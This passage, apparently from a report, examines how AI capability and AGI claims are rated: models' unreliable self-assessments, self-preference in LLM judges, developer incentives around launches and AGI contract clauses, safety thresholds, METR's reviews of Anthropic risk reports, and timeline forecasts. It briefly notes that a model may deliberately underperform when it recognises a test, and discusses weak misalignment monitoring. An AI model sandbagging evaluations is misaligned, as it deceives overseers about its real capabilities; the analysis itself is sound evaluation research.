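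The models' explanations show that they applied different rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose level 4 partly because few people excel in so many fields. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged its performance across fields and chose level 3. Neither used the rule in *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system at the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. The OECD's experts had a similar problem when they rated AI's numeracy with different systems in mind.

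### Descriptions of earlier systems

Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed. That text may contain a lot about earlier AI systems, but it can't include the new model's test results. In Opper's poll, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation for choosing level 3 included the claim that models "similar to me" had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. OpenAI had announced a result like that for GPT-4 in 2023.

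To test whether models' descriptions of themselves are really about them, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own results on nine evaluations, then compared the predictions with what the models did. One evaluation measured capability in different academic subjects, so predicting its results was much like filling in the model's own column of a matrix. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06 for capability and averaged 0.04 across the nine evaluations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

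Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average correlation between their self-ratings and their results to 0.24. But their ratings of how "capable AI agents in general" would do on those questions predicted each model's results about as well, with a correlation of 0.28, so the self-ratings seemed to describe a typical AI system.

The best predictor of capability was the average test result of the other models, with a correlation of 0.83. Other models' scores are therefore a better starting point than the model's own answer for guessing which subjects an untested model is weak in. Models tend to score poorly in the same subjects, so this method would miss an unusual strength or weakness.

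Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from their training text. Their results fit that explanation but don't test it directly. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different descriptions of AI and compare their self-ratings. No such experiment seems to have been published.

### Training and wording

Developers can train a model to sound modest or confident without changing what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. This may be because the reward models that score answers during such training tend to favour confident ones. But this evidence concerns confidence in single answers, and no experiment seems to have measured how far a developer's training shifts a model's rating of itself on an AGI scale.

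The wording of a request also affects a model's estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before judging a piece of code, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for working code and 12 points for faulty code. Its estimates had been far too high, so the new wording made them more accurate on average, but it didn't help the model tell working code from faulty code. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for faulty code than for working code, although this difference could have been due to chance.

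Models also give more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves, and they predicted higher capability scores. Opper used only one wording, so its poll can't show how many models would have chosen another level if asked, for example, about their weakest field.

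### Do models favour their own work?

A model could rate itself by taking a test and marking its own answers, but it might mark them too generously. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of medical answers ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when judges used detailed marking criteria, and was stronger when a judge recognised its own work.

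When a model seems to favour its own answers, much of the effect may come from uncertainty about which answer is right. Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong, then chooses its own answer over a correct one 40% of the time. If it also chooses another model's wrong answer over the correct one 36% of the time, only four of those 40 points come from favouring itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added this comparison to the methods of four earlier studies. Uncertainty about the right answer accounted for about 90% of the self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

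Labels alone can create bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, which removed clues from writing style. Without labels, the models didn't favour their own selections, but they gave higher marks to any selection labelled as theirs, even falsely. In the medical study, by contrast, revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. Judges there may have responded to writing style, which remains when names are hidden.

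A model judging its own work can be biased for or against itself. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points more likely to be correct than other models' code, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points more likely to be correct than its own. A rater therefore can't correct a self-marked test by subtracting a fixed amount. An automatic check or several outside judges would be safer.

### The models that forecast AGI

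In 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 language models for the probability of AGI by late 2030. Their paper, *AI Predicts AGI*, set demanding conditions, including that an AI system run a multinational company for a year and achieve record profits. The estimates ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of about 12%. The paper's abstract attributes the highest estimate to GPT-4o, but its tables list pplx-70b-online as the highest and GPT-4o at 45%.

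Davide and colleagues compared the median with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027. They took the similar figures as a sign that models can match human forecasts. This is weak evidence, because the survey used a different year and a different definition. The prompt also gave the models a starting probability of 1%, which most of them adjusted to reach their answers. About half cited other people's forecasts, so the models may have been repeating expert opinion instead of forecasting independently.

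Each model then marked all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as the clarity of the reasoning. Davide and colleagues divided the mark each model gave itself by the average mark it received from the others. The result ranged from 0.60 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which marked itself 40% lower than the others did, to 1.19 for DBRX, which marked itself 19% higher.

But most of this difference comes from how strictly each model marked everyone:

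| | Mark for its own forecast | Average mark it gave to the others | Average mark it received from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| DBRX | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Gemini gave itself a mark only 10% lower than those it gave others, and DBRX gave itself one only 4% higher. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, gave themselves lower marks, which may also be because they marked all forecasts more strictly. The top four models on that leaderboard gave all the forecasts an average of 3.7, while the bottom two gave 4.8.

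Individual models' marks agreed very little. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical marks and near 0 when they hardly agree, was 0.04. Averaging all 16 models' marks gave a much more consistent ranking, with a value of 0.80 for consistency of order. However, pplx-70b-online's forecast of 47.6% received the best average mark even though it was the furthest from the researchers' survey that the study used as its reference.

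### Giving self-prediction its own row

A system's predictions about specific tasks can still be useful. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested predicted better than chance which short programming tasks they would solve. This ability matters most when failure has serious consequences, because a system that can predict when it is likely to fail can decline the task or ask for help. It is also part of metacognition, one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, so it should have a row in the matrix.

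It is less clear whether larger or newer models are better at rating their own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better at it. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would solve, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Blandfort and Pawar found no significant difference between frontier models and smaller ones. Suvarna and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 on the command tasks, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the two smaller models. But predicting a 73% chance of success on every task, which was GLM-5.2's average success rate, would have scored about 0.20. The larger model's better score therefore doesn't show that it could tell in advance which tasks it would fail.

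To fill in this row, a tester should collect the system's predictions before it attempts the tasks, then report its success rate, overconfidence and AUROC together. Asking a different model to predict the same results would also help. If the other model does just as well, the system may only be judging how hard the tasks are for AI in general. Its predictions would still be useful to someone choosing tasks for it, but they wouldn't be evidence that it can assess its own particular strengths.

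The row also needs a human baseline, since people are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues didn't have one for their programming tasks, but they cite research by Trent Cash and others that compared people and language models on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models were usually at least as good as people at predicting which questions they would get right. An AI system could therefore be badly overconfident and still have no gap in this row.

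## What happens when developers rate their own systems?

A developer has much better evidence about its model than the model's own answers can provide. Its staff can run the model thousands of times before release, search the training data for copies of test questions and choose the harness. They also know about models that nobody outside has seen. An outsider filling in a matrix on July 15, 2026, would have left out Anthropic's most capable model at the time, which the company called Model 2 and used only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a month later, rates Model 2 slightly above Mythos 5, which outside testers had examined in June.

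A developer with full access to its system can still get a rating wrong. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

Developers also have a stake in the result. A reputation for being close to AGI is valuable to a company like OpenAI, which raised $110 billion in February 2026. But a high rating can also oblige a company to add safeguards that delay a release or restrict who can use it. A contract can give a company a reason to rate a system higher or lower, depending on which party it is. Readers therefore have to work out what each company stood to gain, rather than lowering every rating a little to correct for self-interest.

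### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

It isn't clear which definition of AGI developers should use. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, while The Next Web (2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Brockman has also described AGI in a way that no test can check. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack article quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

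The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contains results that readers can compare. Its first paragraph names three tests, and Astra scored at or near the maximum on all of them. Tables at the end of the post include others on which it came behind a competitor:

| Test | Where in the post | GPT-6 Astra | Best competitor listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | First paragraph | 97.6% | 90.2% (Claude Fable 5) |
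| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | First paragraph | 99.9% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | First paragraph | 100% | 70% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Intelligence Index (combined score) | Tables only | 61.2 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Tables only | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Coding Agent Index | Tables only | 67.0 | 68.1 (Claude Opus 5) |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the last three rows, but someone who read only the first paragraph would get a very different impression of the model.

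The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is also misleading. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with two settings changed, while the competitor's 30.2% matches its score in the standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra led by about 33 points instead of 70.

OpenAI quoted praise from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. In its own analysis, ARC Prize made the same point about efficiency but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI", a caveat that OpenAI's post doesn't include.

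The ExploitBench result shows how useful a developer's extra tests can be. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the benchmark's older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new set may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some vulnerabilities in it may be impossible to exploit. But 39% is probably a better guide to how Astra would do on new software, and it appears much further down the post than the 100%.

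The launch tables contain no score for GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025 that is based on real tasks from dozens of occupations. GDPval is closer to the charter's definition of AGI than any of the three tests in the first paragraph. OpenAI may have had a harmless reason for leaving it out, such as saturation, but readers still lack the most relevant evidence for Brockman's claim.

### Choosing which results to publish

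A company can make a model look better without reporting false numbers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above that version's true level. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and there is nothing wrong with releasing the best one. Testing the winner again on new votes would show how much of its lead came from luck.

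The version that is rated also has to be the one that people can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the leaderboard. The released version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and revised their rules.

Readers can now see some of the selection behind published scores. OpenAI states under its launch tables that each figure is the highest score from any reasoning effort setting. ARC Prize published all 12 of Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, including the weak ones. These disclosures help readers who look for them. On launch day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6 Astra* both the special harness and the model's lower place on the Intelligence Index.

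### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a judgement about AGI could have changed the business relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the terms developed:

| Date | Who would decide | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Only the charter's general definition was public |
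| 2023 agreement, reported in 2024 | Not disclosed | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Not disclosed |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None |

The profit criterion is harder to check than it looks because it reportedly required systems with the *ability* to generate the money. Someone would have had to make a business forecast about whether OpenAI's technology could earn $100 billion.

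Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, a declaration of AGI verified by an independent panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. The panel was a sensible answer to that conflict, but Microsoft didn't say in the announcement who would sit on it or what definition of AGI they would apply.

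The panel is no longer needed. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

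This makes Brockman's statement weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel that could reject it. In September 2026, he could announce an AGI era without anyone having to verify it or any change to what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Another contract may still depend on AGI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that part of Amazon's investment might depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or selling shares to the public. According to GeekWire, the filings commit Amazon to investing $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if certain events happen. One is a public share offering, and the other is blacked out. Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI wasn't "doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That rules out a contract like Microsoft's, but not necessarily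 one in which AGI triggers a payment. If AGI is the blacked-out event, OpenAI's additional $35 billion depends on a definition that the public can't read.

### When a high rating brings stricter rules

Company safety frameworks give developers an incentive to underrate their systems. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A threshold works like a met/not met row in a capability matrix, but a "met" rating means the company has to pay for those safeguards.

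Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI rated Astra as the first model to reach it. The company slowed the release for more safety testing and restricted the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A company has little reason to exaggerate a rating that delays its own product, so this rating is more credible than the talk of an AGI era. But it still partly serves OpenAI's interests, because it advertises the model to organisations that want to find weaknesses in their own software.

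Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research and development. In its August 2026 report, it rated the overall risk from such automation as low and said its models had not reached the threshold. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

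Anthropic had also changed this threshold since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a criterion, for example if it is too vague to apply. But when both the criterion and the model have changed, two "not met" ratings don't show that the gap has stayed the same size. To compare the gaps, the company would have to rate both models against both versions of the criterion.

As models approach the maximum score on tests, their ratings depend more on what staff think. In an earlier system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic reported a survey of employees who used its model heavily. Their median estimate was a twofold increase in productivity, and their average estimate was more than a threefold increase. A few very high answers must have pulled the average up.

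METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and concluded that a staff survey provided little support for the company's case because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and the answers were badly calibrated.

Even accurate answers wouldn't measure the speed of research as a whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half spent programming and half spent waiting for experiments. If AI doubles the speed of programming, the project takes 75 hours. Researchers could truthfully report that they program twice as fast, but the project moves only 1.33 times as fast.

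### Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

METR found direct evidence that programmers may not be able to judge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. According to Willison, METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Otherwise, programmers might have used AI mostly on easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

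Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the blog Second Thoughts reports that the programmers afterwards estimated AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken roughly 80.

The slowdown is an uncertain estimate, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it applies to experts who used early 2025 tools on familiar code, so citing it as the effect of AI on programming today would be a mistake. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant to staff surveys, because it shows that people can use a tool for months and still be badly wrong about how much time it saves them. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains, but it means a survey can't rule out a large error.

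METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI tools had improved, and many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without them. METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI.

Suppose that AI saves half of all programmers 50% of their time and the other half 10%, an average of 30%. If the first group stays out of the trial because it refuses to give up AI, researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. METR thought AI had probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, as quoted in the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

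The more people depend on AI, the harder it is to run the experiment that would check their own estimates. A company could still require some employees to do randomly chosen tasks without AI, but this would slow down work the company wants to speed up.

### A correct conclusion with weak support

An outside reviewer can agree with a developer's rating but not with the argument for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion, and noted that much of the case rested on evidence the public couldn't see.

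The same thing happened with another part of the August report, on whether misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) might cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

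A low risk rating may still hold for a somewhat more capable model if it rests on safeguards, but if it rests on the model not being capable enough to do serious harm, each new model weakens the case for it. By METR's reasoning, Anthropic's safety rating for the July models depended on a remaining capability gap, which the company was working to close.

In November, METR reviewed the section on automated research, this time with much more access to internal data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had rated as not met. METR did not conclude that the threshold had been met, but a matrix that gave only Anthropic's rating would hide the disagreement.

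### How much does outside testing help?

Outside testers don't share the developer's financial interest in a result, but they depend on the developer for access. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

The terms improved on October 15, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether any important finding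 depended on it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that access isn't enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges believes that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

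METR's November review is some evidence against the first objection, since METR published a finding that Anthropic probably didn't want. It doesn't answer the last objection, because METR could say that the models might have crossed a threshold but couldn't make Anthropic act on that.

Competitors might test a system more strictly than its developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic planned to test each other's models, but Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Governments could also require tests, but The Next Web notes that review before release is voluntary in the United States, and that the European Union can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release,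 even though this could delay products that Microsoft profits from as a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Even an independent tester with full authority needs tests that are hard enough. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which would make its rating too low no matter who runs the test.

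### Private questions and criteria fixed in advance

Private test sets reduce contamination, but they don't stop a developer from reporting the best of several runs or choosing a favourable harness, as OpenAI did for Astra on ARC Prize's semi-private games.

It also matters who keeps the questions private. Several rows in OpenAI's launch tables come from internal tests of design, data science and database work. Competitors can't have trained on those questions, but nobody outside the company can check whether the tasks are fair or happen to suit OpenAI's models. The secrecy would protect readers as well as the developer only if an independent organisation held the questions and ran the test.

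Developers can limit a different kind of bias by publishing their criteria before the result. If a company announces which tests, harness and number of runs it will use, it can't switch to others without anyone noticing when the scores come in. Marcus and Brundage set the pass mark for their list of ten tasks beforehand. Brockman didn't set one, so no result from Astra could have counted against his claim.

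Fixed criteria help less when there is no settled way to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. She worries that the science is too immature for talk of auditing them, and argues that the evidence itself should be public. For example, Anthropic had set its threshold for automated research before METR's November review, and METR had extensive access to internal data. Neither organisation could point to a test that showed whether the models had crossed the threshold.

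## Does a shrinking gap show how near AGI is?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an AGI Score of 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 57%. That is a gain of 30 points in 29 months, so a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029.

Other ways of extending the same results give very different dates:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score, same proportional growth | 27% | 57% | Mid-2027 |
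| AGI Score, straight line | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Fourati's area measure, straight line | 7% | 24% | 2036 |

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability can support a claim about the speed of progress. Such a claim needs an interval scale, where every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. The percentage of criteria met would match the percentage of time elapsed only if every percentage point took equally long to gain.

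The straight line is also hard to check. It reaches 74% in December 2026, but as of August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had published no third score to compare with it.

### Where the 30 points came from

The table breaks down the gain between the two models. The last column extends a separate straight line for each ability.

| Ability | Points gained | Points still missing | Full marks at the same pace |
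|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |
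| **Total** | **30** | **43** | |

A third of the gain came from adding sight and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both because the version they rated couldn't process images or audio. The two points gained in working memory also came from tasks that use images or combine several senses, so added senses account for 12 of the 30 points. This was real progress, but a developer can add a missing sense only once. Another ten points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 has full marks and can't gain any more.

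The three abilities that didn't improve account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If their trend lines are extended separately, they never reach full marks, but that forecast is no more believable than the 2029 date from the overall trend line. An ability can improve for years without changing the score and then add several points at once, because a system earns points only by reaching pass marks.

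### The last criterion sets the date

If AGI requires every criterion on a list, it arrives when a system meets the last one. A model could reach 90% in 2027 and stay there for a decade because nobody had worked out how to give it long-term memory.

Suppose five criteria remain unmet, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2030. If the criteria are independent, the chance that all five are met by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they are always met together, it is 50%. Independent criteria would each need a chance of about 87% for the chance of meeting all five to reach 50%.

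Progress on different abilities is probably partly linked. More computing power and better training methods improve many abilities at once, and a war or a strict new law could delay them all. But long-term memory storage stayed at zero while the rest of the AGI Score rose by 30 points, so past progress elsewhere is weak evidence about that row.

When one criterion is much harder than the others, the correlation between them hardly matters. If four criteria each have a 95% chance of being met and memory has a 30% chance, the chance of meeting all five is 24%, assuming independence. Correlation could raise this to at most 30%, because meeting all five can't be more likely than meeting the memory criterion alone.

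The same arithmetic applies to forecasting questions that combine several criteria. Marcus and Brundage's list requires eight of its ten tasks to be completed. If each task had an independent 50% chance of being completed by some date, the chance of completing at least eight by then would be about 5%, and all ten 0.1%. A forecaster who estimates a date for each task and uses the average to answer the whole question will usually give a date that is too early.

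### Asking what each missing ability needs

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) asked what kind of advance would be needed for each ability on which GPT-5 lost points. They distinguished between ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift that reshapes the field. Khoja is one of the researchers behind the AGI Score.

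| Missing ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-4o scored 44% on part of a spatial test and GPT-5 scored 71%, against 89% for people | Ordinary research |
| Intuitive physics | The best models did little better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible | Probably ordinary research |
| Spatial working memory | GPT-4o scored 39% and GPT-5 scored 60%, still below people | Ordinary research |
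| Avoiding invented facts | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30% of questions, but Claude models did so far less often | Ordinary research |
| Audio | A start-up's voice models were better than those of the largest companies | Ordinary research, with more effort |
| Long-term memory storage | Models couldn't keep learning after training | A standard breakthrough |

This is a better method than drawing a line through the total because it gives reasons that readers can dispute individually. The case for audio and invented facts is strong, since one company had already done much better than another. The case for intuitive physics is much weaker. Models had barely begun to pass the test, and although Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to help, they acknowledged that researchers such as Yann LeCun think it may take more fundamental advances.

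Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To pass 95%, even a model with full marks for everything else would need at least six of the ten points for long-term memory storage. The forecast therefore depends largely on when Khoja expects a breakthrough in long-term memory storage.

The straight line through the two AGI Scores passes 95% in the second half of 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. This agreement doesn't make the line more trustworthy, because the line keeps rising past 90%, where the score would stop without a breakthrough in memory.

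### Adding up the gaps

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, rested partly on a different kind of gap table. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times faster. The company could also afford to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer.

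Their "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people have worked for up to eight hours. It first estimates when AI will match the best human on those tasks, then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch each estimated the gaps in months, assuming that AI kept progressing at its 2024 pace:

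| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Projects specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
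| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the model adds the gaps together. But in most capability matrices, researchers can work on all the rows at once, so the date depends on the slowest row.

The sums are only a rough guide to the model's results. Each figure is the middle of a wide range, and some ranges are lopsided. Lifland thought coping with vague instructions might take from 0.8 to 45 months. A few long delays can add years to the total, while a gap that closes early can shorten it by only a few months. The model also assumes that the gaps are correlated and that AI speeds up research as it improves.

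The forecasters disagreed most about working without ready-made tests. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, so the agents might struggle without a score to check. Lifland thought that a system capable of month-long projects would already have most of the necessary skills. But he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected. Jurkovic called his figure "mostly an intuitive guess".

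In April 2025, the model's median date was 2027 with Jurkovic's estimates, December 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains some of FutureSearch's doubts, including the difficulty of dividing a project among a team of agents and combining their work. In May, after outside criticism, Lifland changed several assumptions, such as how quickly returns to research diminish. These changes alone moved his median to March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095, while the gaps between AI and the target were the same as a month earlier.

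### METR's time horizon

METR avoids percentages by measuring tasks in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the resulting chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

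METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H ÷ t)))**

- **t** is the time the task takes a person.
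- **H** is the model's 50% time horizon.
- **β** (beta) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures give a β of about 0.56, which implies that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

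The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

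Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These values are uncertain because few of the tasks are that long. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, a factor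 of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so these errors have little effect on a forecast.

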